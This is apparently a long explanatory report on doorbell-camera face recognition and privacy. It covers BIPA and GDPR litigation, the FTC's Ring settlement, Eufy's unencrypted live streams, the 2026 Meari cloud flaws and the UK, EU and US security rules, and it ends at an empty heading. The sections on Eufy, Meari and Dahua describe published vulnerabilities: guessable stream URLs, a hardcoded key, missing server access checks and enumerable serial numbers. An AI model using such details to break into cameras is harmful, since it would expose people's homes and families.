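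Miller, a Californian and the plaintiff in the last of the three lawsuits, alleges that Nest cameras captured her face as she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes. She says the system saves a faceprint of everyone in view, including children, and that Google doesn't disclose how long it keeps images of unfamiliar faces. She also alleges that Google disables the feature in Illinois because it knows the practice is legally sensitive. When Levine updated the account on 3 October, no court had certified a class or found Google liable.

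The plaintiffs also complain that the intrusion "goes beyond scanning faces", according to Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data*. They may be referring to a practice noted by the law firm Baird Holm. Its *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) says that Nest also uses signals such as body size and clothing colour to recognise people whose faces are hidden. Clothing colour is not a biometric identifier under BIPA or most similar laws, even when it helps a company recognise someone.

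### Proving that it was your face

Amazon's first argument is hard for almost any bystander to answer, because a plaintiff in a US federal court must show an injury of their own. It isn't enough that Ring has measured millions of other people's faces. In his original complaint, Sigwalt says he visited homes, did not know about the feature, and believes Ring has his face template, but he cites no address, date or alert.

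He would find it difficult to say much more, because a visitor cannot tell which doorbells have the feature on. Even if the owner had turned it on, the software may have missed him in bad light or at a distance.

The best evidence that a camera measured someone's face is a profile with a picture in the owner's library. A guest can ask the owner, as a friend, to look for it and perhaps take a screenshot. A courier would have to ask strangers, and quickly, because Ring deletes an unnamed profile after 30 days without another recognition. So the people these cameras measure most often may have the least chance of proving it. A shorter retention period protects them in other ways, but it also destroys their evidence sooner.

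Ring's own records might show who belongs to the proposed class, but its libraries are organised by owner. Unless owners have entered full names, identifying the whole class would require searching every library for each claimant's face. Amazon told EFF that it could not do this kind of search.

This is difficult for both sides. Sigwalt asserts that Ring's records can identify the members of the class, which, if true, helps to show that the data identifies people. If Ring replies that it cannot tell who anyone is, it weakens the argument for a class but also concedes that bystanders cannot find out from Ring whether it holds data on their faces. Coughenour handled a similar problem in *Wise* by letting the plaintiff seek evidence from Ring first. Evanson could do the same, though she might reasonably ask the plaintiffs for at least one house where the owner confirms that the feature was on.

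### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, applies to all personal data, including ordinary video of a recognisable person. Anyone who uses such data needs a legal ground for it. The GDPR exempts what people do in the course of "a purely personal or household activity", which normally covers a camera that films only the owner's living room or back garden.

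In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a home camera covering even part of a public space is not exempt, as a purely household activity, from the directive that preceded the GDPR. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had fixed a camera under his eaves after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When somebody fired a catapult at a window, the footage led police to two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. The court did not say that Ryneš had to take the camera down, and it noted that the law could take account of his interest in protecting his property and family. Most doorbell cameras face a street, so the household exemption does not cover most of them.

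*Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021) applied the same principle to Ring devices in England. Mary Fairhurst complained that her neighbour Jon Woodard's cameras intruded on her home and the shared access to it. A county court judge in Oxford found that he had harassed her and breached data protection law. The judge accepted the doorbell's video as justified because it caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past. He was not justified in recording sound, which the devices picked up from much further away than he needed to protect his home. The court treated the householder as legally responsible and weighed each function of a device separately, but a county court decision does not bind other judges, and the case involved no face recognition.

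The GDPR has stricter rules for faceprints than for ordinary footage. It prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless a specific exception applies, and for a private doorbell the realistic exception is explicit consent. An ordinary photograph or video counts as biometric data only once someone processes it for recognition.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, discusses a hotel that uses face recognition to tell the manager when a VIP arrives in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. The VIPs have agreed, but the system must measure every other guest's face to find them, so the Board considers it unlawful unless all the other guests have agreed too. Familiar Faces works in much the same way, measuring the face of everyone who comes to the door to find the owner's family. The Board also says that deleting a non-consenting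 visitor's template almost immediately does not remove the need for consent, because the system made the template to tell people apart. Facebook, however, won *Zellmer* on nearly the same facts.

| What the software does with a bystander's face | BIPA, as the Ninth Circuit reads it | GDPR, for a camera facing the street |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the face and draws a box | Not covered | Ordinary rules for personal data |
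| Makes a faceprint, finds no match, deletes it at once | Probably not covered | Explicit consent or another exception needed |
| Keeps the faceprint without a name and matches it later | Unsettled | Explicit consent or another exception needed |
| Saves the faceprint under a name | Almost certainly covered | Explicit consent or another exception needed |

The Board's guidelines are no longer binding in the UK, but the British rules on biometric data remain very similar. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells householders whose cameras film beyond their boundary to put up a sign, record no more than they need, and respond to people who ask for copies of footage of themselves or ask for it to be deleted. In its guidance on biometric recognition, written for organisations, the regulator treats explicit consent as the most likely basis for processing the data. A sign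 on the gate notifies a courier about the camera, but the courier does not give explicit consent by walking past it.

The British courier has less protection in practice than in law. The regulator has told people in disputes over domestic cameras that it is unlikely to take formal action against a householder. The courier's remaining option is a private claim like Fairhurst's, which few people would bring over a single delivery.

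### Owner or company?

If a courier's face is added to a face library without permission, the owner and the company can each blame the other. The owner bought the camera, aimed it and switched on recognition, while the company designed the feature and runs it on its own servers, as Ring (2025) confirmed to EFF.

The GDPR holds the "controller" responsible, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, and there can be more than one. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, even though the shop never saw the data. By that reasoning, an owner who turns on Familiar Faces probably shares responsibility for collecting the courier's face data. Ring seems to bear at least as much responsibility, because it decides how the matching works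 and how long an unnamed profile lasts. Owners also cannot instruct Ring to skip one visitor's face, which weakens any argument that Ring merely processes data on their instructions.

The household exemption would not help the company either. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing. If a living room camera uses the cloud to recognise a guest, the owner may be exempt while the company is not.

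BIPA applies to whoever collects or otherwise obtains the data, which, read literally, includes a company that makes faceprints and keeps them on its own servers. Its definition of a private entity includes individuals, so a camera's owner could in theory be liable too. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over fingerprint and face unlocking on Apple's phones. It held that Apple neither possessed nor collected the data, because the data stayed on the user's device under the user's control. A camera company that moved recognition from its cloud into the home could try the same defence, although the phone users in the Apple case had chosen to enrol their own faces. If the defence succeeded for a doorbell, a courier whose face was recorded would be left with a claim against the householder, who is less likely to know the law and much less able to pay.

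Companies usually answer privacy claims by pointing to an agreement. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a California judge dismissed a user's claim because the user had agreed to Meta's use of personal data when signing up. Visitors to a front door have made no such agreement with Amazon, which has only the camera owner's. Amazon's UK announcement stressed that the feature is off by default and shows users prompts, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. Under BIPA, though, consent must come from the person measured or that person's legal representative, and a householder is not a courier's representative. Under the GDPR, too, consent must come from the courier. Ring can plausibly treat the owner's choice as enough only in the American states without such a rule, which is why the motion before Evanson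 matters well beyond Virginia.

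## Two enforcement cases, against Ring and the sellers of Eufy cameras

A bystander who sues over face recognition has to show that a camera measured their own face, but a regulator can act for the public when a company misleads its customers or handles their data carelessly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled such a case with Ring in 2023, and New York's attorney general settled one with three distributors of Eufy cameras in January 2025. Both cases concerned who could access the footage that faceprints come from, though neither was mainly about face recognition.

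### Ring's staff and their access to video

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos, so a support agent helping one customer could watch videos from thousands of others. Many of the videos came from bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries. The complaint also alleges that Ring stored the videos unencrypted and that, until July 2017, nothing stopped staff from downloading and sharing them.

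Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, both customers and colleagues. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a co-worker reported him, her supervisor told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not escalate the report until noticing that the man was watching only "pretty girls". Ring then fired him.

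Ring restricted access to customers' videos in stages. From September 2017, support agents needed the customer's consent, but hundreds of other employees and contractors kept full access. In January 2018, another employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her recordings. The next month, Ring limited engineers to videos they needed for their work, and in February 2019 it began requiring the customer's consent for most staff. Even after the 2018 change, an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings. A whistleblower also told Ring that a former employee had handed out Ring devices and secretly watched the people who used them.

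The FTC argues that Ring cannot know how often this happened, because Ring learned of the known cases only when someone reported them. The FTC infers that numerous other incidents are "highly likely", which is reasonable given that no automatic check caught any of the known cases.

Ring also had people watch customers' videos and label the people and objects in them to train its algorithms. Before December 2017, its terms mentioned using recordings to improve products, but not that staff and contractors would watch them. Ring then described the practice in its privacy policy and treated a ticked box as consent. In early 2018, it restricted this work to public videos and videos from staff, contractors, friends and family who had agreed in writing. The FTC mentions that visitors appeared in the reviewed videos, but it faults Ring only for not asking its customers for consent.

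### How outsiders got into 55,000 accounts

The outside attackers could log in as the owner without breaking into Ring's servers. In credential stuffing, an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from one website and tries them on another, which works on anyone who reuses a password. In a brute force attack, software guesses passwords until one works.

Ring accepted passwords as weak as "abcd1234" and allowed thousands of login requests per second from a single internet address. In an internal document from 2019, a Ring employee suggested that half a dozen a day would be appropriate. An attacker can try a million stolen logins in about 17 minutes at 1,000 a second, but would need more than 450 years at six a day. In May 2019, Ring introduced optional two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Fewer than 2% of customers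 adopted it that year.

According to the FTC's complaint, attackers compromised the accounts of about 55,000 US Ring customers between January 2019 and March 2020. In at least 910 of those accounts, covering about 1,250 devices, they took more invasive steps, such as watching a video or viewing the customer's profile. The FTC's press release goes further than the complaint, saying that hackers accessed the videos, live streams and profiles of approximately 55,000 customers. The complaint also mentions access to "hundreds of thousands of videos", which presumably includes videos the attackers could have opened but may not have.

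About 40% of the 1,250 devices were models sold for indoor use, although these make up a small part of Ring's range. Some attackers used the cameras' speakers to shout racist slurs at children, demand a ransom in Bitcoin and tell one person "Tonight you die". In at least 20 cases the attackers kept their access for more than a month.

These takeovers were a technical failure, and standard defences such as limits on login attempts would have made them much harder. The spying by staff was mostly a failure of access policy, since Ring had permitted the access that employees used. Using videos for training without proper consent was also a policy failure. Neither two-factor authentication for customers nor a consent rule for staff would have stopped both the engineer and the hackers.

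Two of Ring's failures are harder to classify as technical or policy failures. Ring did not encrypt stored videos until August 2019, which was a technical lapse, but this kind of encryption does little to stop an employee whose login has permission to open the files. Its lack of monitoring was also technical, and it let the policy failure continue unnoticed.

Ring (2023) denied breaking the law and said it had promptly fixed the problems itself, well before the FTC began its inquiry. It made two-step verification compulsory for all customers in 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s Ring and FTC Settle Charges of Privacy Violations*. The FTC's dates confirm that the main changes came years before the settlement. Ring's claim that it acted promptly is harder to accept, because about 18 months passed between the first known case of spying and the general consent rule, and Ring had experienced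 credential stuffing since 2017.

### What Ring had to pay and delete

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The FTC later sent more than $5.6 million of this to customers in 117,044 payments, which averaged about $48.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) also required Ring to delete three things:

- recordings from before March 2018 that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development, within 30 days
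- all "face embeddings" collected before March 2018, within 90 days
- any models or algorithms developed even partly from those annotated recordings, also within 90 days

The last item matters because a company that deletes only its training videos keeps what it learned from them. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible, but only if its chief executive explained why under oath.

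The order defines a face embedding as any data derived from an image of a person's face, which is broader than a faceprint. The complaint does not mention face recognition, so the deletion clause does not establish that Ring had made faceprints. Michelle Wise had alleged in her 2020 lawsuit that it had, and the FTC presumably had some reason to include the clause, but neither is proof.

Ring must also run a privacy and security programme for 20 years. Its staff may watch private recordings only for listed reasons, such as a legal demand or the customer's explicit consent, and Ring must log each time they open one. An independent assessor checks the programme every two years. Ring has to offer multi-factor authentication only as an option, which is less than it was already doing.

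The programme protects "covered information", defined as login details, payment card and bank account numbers, and recordings, including photographs, but the definition does not list faceprints. Under Ring's present face feature, the programme therefore seems to cover a courier's picture but may not cover the faceprint computed from it. The order mentions face embeddings only where it requires the old ones to be deleted.

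Bystanders gained little else from the settlement. Consent to human review comes from an "authorized user", meaning the account's owner or someone the owner has given access. Ring had to email a notice about the case to people who had accounts before February 2018, but not to the guests and couriers in their videos.

### Paul Moore's tests of a Eufy doorbell

Ring's customers at least knew that their video went to the company's servers. Eufy, a brand of the Chinese electronics company Anker, sold its cameras to people who wanted to avoid that. Its website advertised "No Clouds or Costs" and, 9to5Google reported, promised that "no one has access to your data but you".

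In November 2022 Paul Moore, a British security consultant, published tests of his Eufy Doorbell Dual. He had not signed up for cloud storage. MacRumors' *Anker's Eufy Cameras Caught Uploading Content to the Cloud Without User Consent* reports that he let the doorbell capture his image, then switched off the HomeBase, Eufy's home storage device. He could still open the image through Eufy's website.

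Android Central's *Security researcher says Eufy has a big security problem* reports that the doorbell had uploaded both the camera's picture and a separate image of Moore's face to servers that Eufy rents from Amazon. The face image came with his username, another user ID and an ID for the face itself, labelled "AI_Face_ID". In a second video, Moore deleted the clips in the app and showed that the images were still on the servers.

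He then triggered a different camera, registered to a different username and connected to a different HomeBase. Eufy's system appeared to attach the same face ID to his picture. If so, he had been recognised across two accounts that were supposed to be separate, because two isolated home systems would have no obvious way to assign his face the same ID.

The test involved one man and two cameras, and it did not show where the faces were compared or whether a faceprint had left either device. A face image with an ID is not itself a faceprint. Android Central therefore went too far when it wrote that the test "proves" Eufy was storing face recognition data in its cloud and letting cameras identify people stored by other owners. A shared ID would still be serious, because it would let the company follow one person from camera to camera without knowing their name.

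Moore told Android Central that after his experiment, Eufy removed one of the network requests he had relied on and encrypted others so heavily that the uploads were almost impossible to detect. The changes made it harder for an attacker to find the images, but they also kept outsiders from easily repeating the experiment to check whether the uploads had stopped.

### Eufy's answers

Eufy confirmed the uploads and explained that Moore had chosen phone notifications with a small preview picture instead of the default, which was text only. Its servers needed a copy of the picture to send it to his phone. Eufy apologised for not having made this clear and rewrote the setting. TidBITS's *Eufy Home Security Cameras Caught Uploading Footage to the Cloud* (2022) includes a reader's copy of the new text, which warns that preview thumbnails "will be temporarily stored in the cloud".

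This explains why a picture left the home, but not why it carried a face ID or remained after Moore deleted the clip. Eufy said its servers deleted thumbnails automatically, but did not tell Android Central how soon. It also disputed that strangers could open the thumbnails, because Moore had retrieved them in a browser where he was already logged in.

Eufy also described the encryption inconsistently. In November it said the thumbnails used "server-side encryption". In a longer statement on 19 December, Eufy (2022) said they used end-to-end encryption, which, unlike server-side encryption, would normally prevent the company itself from viewing them.

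In the same statement, Eufy flatly denied sending face recognition data to the cloud. But it also acknowledged that the Doorbell Dual, the model Moore had tested, had used the Amazon server to share the first image of a newly added person with the owner's other cameras. Eufy said it had since changed the doorbell to send that image over the home network or a direct connection. The system may well have compared faces locally, as Eufy maintained, even though a picture used to set up the comparison passed through the cloud. The admission covers only sharing within one owner's system, so it does not explain a face ID shared between two accounts.

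Moore also reported that he could watch his camera live without logging in. The technology site The Verge obtained the method and played streams from across the United States in VLC, a free media player. The stream's web address consisted mostly of the camera's serial number in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. The address also included a timestamp that the server should have checked, but the server accepted nonsense words in its place.

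The attack worked only while the camera was awake, and an attacker could not wake it remotely. The Verge first thought that motion alone would start a stream, but its later tests did not confirm this, according to a correction quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerabilities in Eufy Cameras* (2022). The Verge could not tell whether it had been mistaken or Eufy had changed the system overnight.

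Anker at first denied that live footage could be watched in a player such as VLC. A public relations manager told The Verge that this was "not possible", according to Techdirt's *It Took Months For Anker To Finally Admit Its Eufy Cameras Weren't* (2023). In December Eufy also began rewording or deleting privacy promises on its website. Android Central's *Throw away all your Eufy cameras right now* (2022) found that Eufy had deleted a statement about sharing footage with police.

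Anker conceded the point about two months later. According to 9to5Mac's *Anker admits to lying about Eufy security camera encryption; describes future plans*, video sent to the phone app and recordings viewed on the web had end-to-end encryption, but live streams to the web portal had neither encryption nor a login check. Anker said it had fixed the portal and was moving every camera to WebRTC, a standard for live video that encrypts by default. It also promised outside audits and rewards for people who report flaws.

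Anker still described the risk as small. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Anker Admits Eufy Cameras Did Not Offer End-to-End Encryption as Promised* (2023), it said that only 0.1% of daily users used the web portal, and that a user would have had to log in, find the link and choose to share it. New York later investigated the second claim, among other issues.

### What the New York settlement established

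Attorney General Letitia James announced the settlement with Fantasia Trading, Power Mobile Life and Smart Innovation, which distribute Eufy products. Russell's *Home Security Company Pays $450,000 Penalty* reports that the three companies sold more than 100,000 cameras, doorbells and locks between January 2018 and January 2023. The $450,000 they paid comes to less than $4.50 per device.

The investigators confirmed that some video travelled without end-to-end encryption, and part of the way without any encryption. They also confirmed that anyone with the right address could watch an active stream without logging in. According to the law firm Hunton, they further found that "some URLs could be determined" without getting them from a user, while Russell says only that this may have been possible. Either version undercuts Anker's claim that an owner would have had to share the link. The companies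 missed these flaws because they lacked adequate processes for testing their security.

None of the findings that Hunton and Russell report concerns faces, so the settlement gives no official support to Moore's claims about the shared face ID or the images that remained after deletion. It also gives none to his report that the encryption key for his videos was a readable phrase, "ZXSecurity17Cam@", when it should have been a random string.

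The distributors must also regularly show that the developer of the Eufy products has a general security programme, tests its software with outside tools, looks for weaknesses through simulated attacks, and encrypts video in storage and in transit. Hunton describes these as the companies' own duties, but in Russell's fuller account the distributors have to check on the developer. Encryption "in transit" need not be end-to-end, and neither account describes any limit on what Eufy may do with a picture of a visitor's face.

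### Eufy's privacy terms in 2026

Eufy now explains more than it did in 2022. The Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review* finds that preview pictures still go to Amazon's servers if the owner chooses to include them in notifications, and that it is unclear how long they stay there. Text-only notifications avoid this. Full videos go to the cloud only if the owner pays for cloud storage, and end-to-end encryption is a separate setting that is off by default.

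Face recognition is also off by default, and Eufy states that it runs entirely on the device. The reviewer leaves readers to decide how far to trust this, given the company's record. Eufy's claim is hard to check. A camera that still recognises faces with its internet connection blocked can run recognition locally, but it might upload face images once it is back online. A tester who monitors the connection can see how much encrypted data leaves the house and where it goes, but usually not what it contains.

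Eufy's Privacy Commitment page also makes a stronger promise than its formal privacy policy. The page says that footage is "not viewed, shared, or used for other purposes", while the policy allows access by employees, contractors and agents who need the information to process it. This restriction resembles the rule Ring adopted for its engineers in 2018, and how much it protects people depends on who decides which staff need the information.

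### Promises and practice

| What the company promised | What its system did | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Ring: a secure way to watch private rooms | Let all staff open all videos until September 2017 | FTC allegation; Ring settled and denied breaking the law |
| Ring: recordings might help improve its products | Had staff and contractors watch and label them | FTC allegation, as above |
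| Eufy: no cloud | Uploaded preview pictures for some notifications | Eufy confirmed it |
| Eufy: end-to-end encryption | Sent live web streams without it | Anker admitted it; New York confirmed it |
| Eufy: face recognition stays on the device | Sent a face image through Amazon's servers | Eufy admitted it for one doorbell model |
| Eufy: face recognition stays on the device | Apparently gave one face the same ID in two accounts | Moore's test only |

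Ring's promises were vague, so the FTC had to argue that slogans such as "Watch over home" implied digital security, since a camera that a stranger can take over does not protect a home. Eufy's promises were specific enough that one customer could show some of them were false by using a doorbell and a web browser.

Eufy's failures were also easier for outsiders to detect. Moore could find an upload that should not have existed, but Ring customers could not have learned from their own cameras that a Ring engineer was watching their video. Ring now makes specific promises about how long it keeps a visitor's faceprint, but neither the camera's owner nor the visitor can check what happens on Ring's servers.

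## The 2026 flaws in Meari's camera platform

Many cheaper cameras carry the name of a company that designed neither the camera nor the cloud service behind it, so buyers may not know who runs the servers. In May 2026 a researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, disclosed flaws in the platform of Meari Technology, a company in Hangzhou, China, that supplies cameras and cloud services to other brands. As many as 1.1 million baby monitors and security cameras were vulnerable, according to Consumer Reports' *Report Sparks Security Concerns About Meari Technology Baby Monitors*, which takes the figure from The Verge.

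### How 300 brands came to share one cloud

Meari (觅睿科技 in Chinese), founded in 2017, sells cameras that other companies rebrand. The prospectus for its stock market listing (觅睿科技, 2026) describes a single package of hardware, software, cloud service and AI. A brand can order a finished camera with its own logo, or a manufacturer can buy only the electronics module and build a camera around it. Modules brought in 37.5% of Meari's main revenue in 2024, and five customers bought almost 89% of them. Those customers supply online exporters, so a camera can pass through several companies before it reaches a home.

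More than 300 brands in 118 countries rely on Meari's hardware, software and servers, according to *No Fix for Meari IoT Cloud Platform OpenAPI Service* (gHale, 2026). One customer is Dorel, a Canadian seller of children's products and furniture. The arrangement appeals to companies like Dorel because they can sell a baby monitor without employing anyone who writes camera software. Being a customer doesn't show that Dorel's products had the flaws.

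One competent team running a shared platform could protect 300 brands better than 300 small companies could protect themselves, but any mistake it makes affects all of them. Larry Pesce of the security company Finite State, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors and Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*, blames "fragmented accountability" and margins so thin that companies treat security as a cost. The explanation about margins may be true of the brands, but it fits Meari poorly, since the company had a gross margin of 35% in 2024 and made a profit of about 82 million yuan on revenue of 743 million.

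### What Azdoufal found

Azdoufal called the original write-up *Nobody Puts Baby In A Corner*. Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero coordinated the disclosure and wrote public advisories on the flaws.

The first flaw concerns Meari's message server. When a camera detects movement, it sends a short message through this server to the owner's phone. Beardsley (2026) reports in *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL* that the server restricted who could send messages but did not check whether an account had the right to receive a particular camera's messages. Anyone with an ordinary account could therefore receive messages from strangers' cameras, including alert details and links to pictures.

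In a test on one server, this method captured 14,204 messages from 2,117 devices, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-39640 · Emqx · Emqx* (2026). Thus, 1.1 million is an estimate of how many devices the flaws could reach, and nobody has shown that an intruder took data from that many. Positive Technologies recommends updating EMQX, the program that runs the message server, but this is of little use to a parent because the server belongs to Meari.

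The second flaw was that anyone with one of these links could open the picture. Meari kept the pictures from motion alerts in cloud storage rented from Alibaba, and *Meari unauthenticated alert image access in cloud object storage* (Beardsley, 2026) explains that the links required no login and did not expire. Beardsley mentions breastfeeding and diaper changes among the scenes at risk. Meari's software scrambled some baby-monitor pictures, but only the first 1,024 bytes of each file and with a predictable key, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). In a 100-kilobyte picture, that leaves about 99% of the file unchanged.

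The third flaw was in the phone apps. An app can sign its requests with a secret key so that the server can verify they come from a genuine app. Beardsley (2026) reports in *Meari SDK hardcoded cryptographic keys* that Meari built the same keys into apps for several brands, including CloudEdge and its own brand, Arenti. Anyone can download an app and examine it, so a key inside it does not stay secret. A key from one brand's app also worked for other brands on the same system.

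The keys made it easier to exploit a related flaw that revealed a camera's IP address, and therefore its rough location. runZero's *Meari OpenAPI device status IDOR* traces this flaw to the server, which did not check whether the requester was authorized to see the information. Hiding the keys better would have slowed an intruder down but would not have fixed the flaw.

In October 2026 gHale reported two more flaws, found by another researcher, Gabriel Adams. They appear in the last two rows of the table.

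| Flaw | What an intruder needed | What it gave them | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message server (CVE-2026-33356) | An ordinary account | Alerts and picture links from other people's cameras | 7.7 |
| Alert pictures (CVE-2026-33359) | The link | The picture | 7.5 |
| Keys in the apps | A copy of an app | Keys that several brands shared | 8.6 |
| Device status | No account | A camera's internet address | 7.5 |
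| Device settings (CVE-2026-101104) | An ordinary account | Power to change settings on other people's devices | 7.7 |
| Device record (CVE-2026-96613) | An ordinary account | Device credentials, owner details and network data | 6.5 |

Each flaw has a separate score, which understates the danger of the first two. Together, they let a stranger collect pictures from inside other people's homes as the cameras took them. The links would be harmless if only the owner could open them, and the unprotected pictures would be hard to find without the links.

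### Meari's response

Azdoufal and runZero reported the first flaws to Meari on 11 March 2026, two weeks after Meari signed a prospectus that warned investors about malicious intrusion. On 3 April they opened a case with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Meari and Azdoufal exchanged emails through April and May, and public disclosure followed on 11 May. Beardsley's advisories list no fix.

GCVE tags the picture flaw as belonging to a service that only the supplier hosts, so owners could not install an update for it and brands could not issue one. Meari could have fixed it for every brand at once, and may have done so quietly. The October flaws don't show whether it did, but they involve the same basic mistake, a server that fails to check whose device it is dealing with. According to gHale, the October flaws affect all versions of the service, and Meari did not respond when CISA tried to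 coordinate a fix. No known attack was using them at the time.

### Faces without faceprints

There is no evidence that the flaws exposed any faceprints. Beardsley's advisories describe exposed pictures, alerts, device data and keys. The AI functions that Meari advertises to investors include detecting people, pets, falls and a baby whose face is covered, and none of these requires identifying anyone.

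An intruder can run face recognition on the pictures afterwards, though, and a picture is more useful for this than a stolen faceprint because it works with any recognition network. Motion alerts are a good source of faces because the camera takes the picture when something moves, and in a home that is often a person. Some pictures will show only a back or a blur, but an intruder who collected a few weeks of alerts from one camera could group the usable faces and learn who lives there, who visits and when. Ring's Familiar Faces compiles much the same record, but here the owner never switched on face recognition and may have chosen a camera without it.

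To put names to the faces, the intruder would also need labelled photographs from elsewhere or the owner details that the October flaw exposed. Babies are probably the hardest to follow over time because their faces change quickly, while a picture of a parent or babysitter stays useful for years. Better software could also analyse a copied picture later.

A promise that a camera "only detects motion" therefore covers only the company's own use of the picture, and a thief can still use it in other ways. Encrypting the alert pictures end to end would have made the links nearly useless. Requiring a login to open the links would also have stopped strangers, but not Meari's own staff.

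### Other platforms and hijacked cameras

Other suppliers have had similar flaws. Mager and Forte, of the security company Elastic, examined a camera from Wansview, one of the brands that use a platform called AJCloud. As background to their own tests, they describe a flaw that would have let anyone obtain source code, credentials and certificates without logging in. They also cite an estimate by the research firm IPVM that at least a million devices were connected to AJCloud. In October 2026 CISA published flaws in EseeCloud, an app for managing cameras and recorders, that could let an attacker take control of cameras. gHale (2026) reports in *No Fix for Guangzhou Juan IoT Technology EseeCloud* that one of them was a built-in credential and that the developer had no fix.

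These totals count cameras that someone could have reached, and counts of cameras that someone did reach are much smaller. In August 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Hunt.io Research Highlights Remote Access Risks for IP Camera Deployments* reported that the security company Hunt.io had documented more than 14,000 compromised cameras. That is about an eightieth of the Meari figure, but it includes only actual break-ins. A count by another security company, Bitsight, falls between the two. 404 Media's *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet* describes how Bitsight found over 40,000 cameras unsecured on the open internet, in places from hospitals to bird feeders.

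Attackers in Ukraine took over cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua, changed their settings and created accounts for themselves. Ukraine's computer emergency response team did not say how many cameras were taken over, according to *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026). The attackers appear to have used Dahua's cloud service, which finds a camera by its serial number. The serial numbers follow a pattern, so an attacker can guess them in bulk, locate cameras behind a firewall, and then try weak or default passwords or exploit outdated software.

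A strong password and current software would have made a Dahua owner much safer, but would have given a Meari owner almost no protection, because the intruder did not need to log in as the owner. The best defence available to Meari owners was to unplug the camera.

### The UK's rules on passwords and updates

Since 29 April 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has set minimum security rules for internet-connected consumer products. Each product must have its own password or let the user set one. The manufacturer must publish a way to report security problems, say when the person reporting will hear back, and state how long the product will receive security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

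The password rule would have helped with the default passwords in the Dahua attacks, at least on new cameras sold in Britain. It would not have covered any of the three main flaws Azdoufal found. Two of them did not involve passwords, and the rule explicitly excludes cryptographic keys and the keys that apps use to talk to servers.

The reporting rule comes closer, since Meari failed to answer CISA. But the law treats the company that markets a camera under its own name as the manufacturer. For most of these cameras that is the brand, which may be unable to fix Meari's servers. The manufacturer must acknowledge a report and give updates on its progress, but the rules set no deadline for a fix. They also set no minimum period for security updates, so a brand can comply by announcing a short one.

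### Europe's rules, now and from 2027

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorised access, keep data confidential and fix flaws without delay. The act lists security cameras and baby monitors among the "important" products that face stricter checks. Its requirements also cover remote services that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer designed them or is responsible for their design. On a natural reading, a message server open to every account holder would breach these requirements, and so would private pictures that can be viewed without a login.

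It is unclear how that definition applies to white-label cameras. A brand that only buys access to Meari's finished cloud could argue that it is not responsible for the cloud's design, though Meari could not argue this for its own brand, Arenti. Even if the argument succeeded, the brand would still have to take care that bought-in components do not weaken the product. A more certain gap is that the main requirements do not cover cameras sold before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially changes those cameras.

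The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover older products. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also report severe security incidents and inform affected users.

The May disclosure came four months before this reporting duty began. The October flaws came after it began, but they probably did not trigger it, because the duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, and a researcher testing in good faith is not a malicious actor. A company can therefore know that strangers could open its customers' pictures without having to report it under this rule, particularly if it keeps no records that would reveal an attack.

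One European rule did apply when Azdoufal was testing. Since August 2025, the Radio Equipment Directive has required new wireless products that connect to the internet to include safeguards for personal data. However, the directive regulates devices, and the worst of Meari's flaws were on its servers. The directive also refers to protecting "the user and the subscriber", which does not seem to cover a babysitter, who is neither.

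### The US Cyber Trust Mark

In March 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the Cyber Trust Mark, a label for wireless consumer products that pass tests at an accredited laboratory. The criteria include access control and data protection, and cover the app and cloud service as well as the device. A proper test against them should have caught at least the openly accessible pictures. The FCC also bars companies on its national security list, which includes Dahua, from using the label.

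But the mark is voluntary, and the programme has struggled to start. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC began investigating its ties to China. No product carried the mark at that point. Amazon, Walmart and Target sell Meari's products, according to its prospectus. They could insist on the mark before they stock a camera, but the FCC's rules do not require them to.

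## Experiments on wrong matches, forged faces and reconstructed faces

A doorbell can label a visitor with the wrong name even if no one has broken into a server or an account. How often this happens depends mainly on the doorbell's false match rate, which Ring does not publish. The best public measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests recognition software submitted by developers. NIST's photographs come from border crossings, visa applications and police files, so most are of better quality than a doorbell is likely to capture.

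### Wrong names without an attacker

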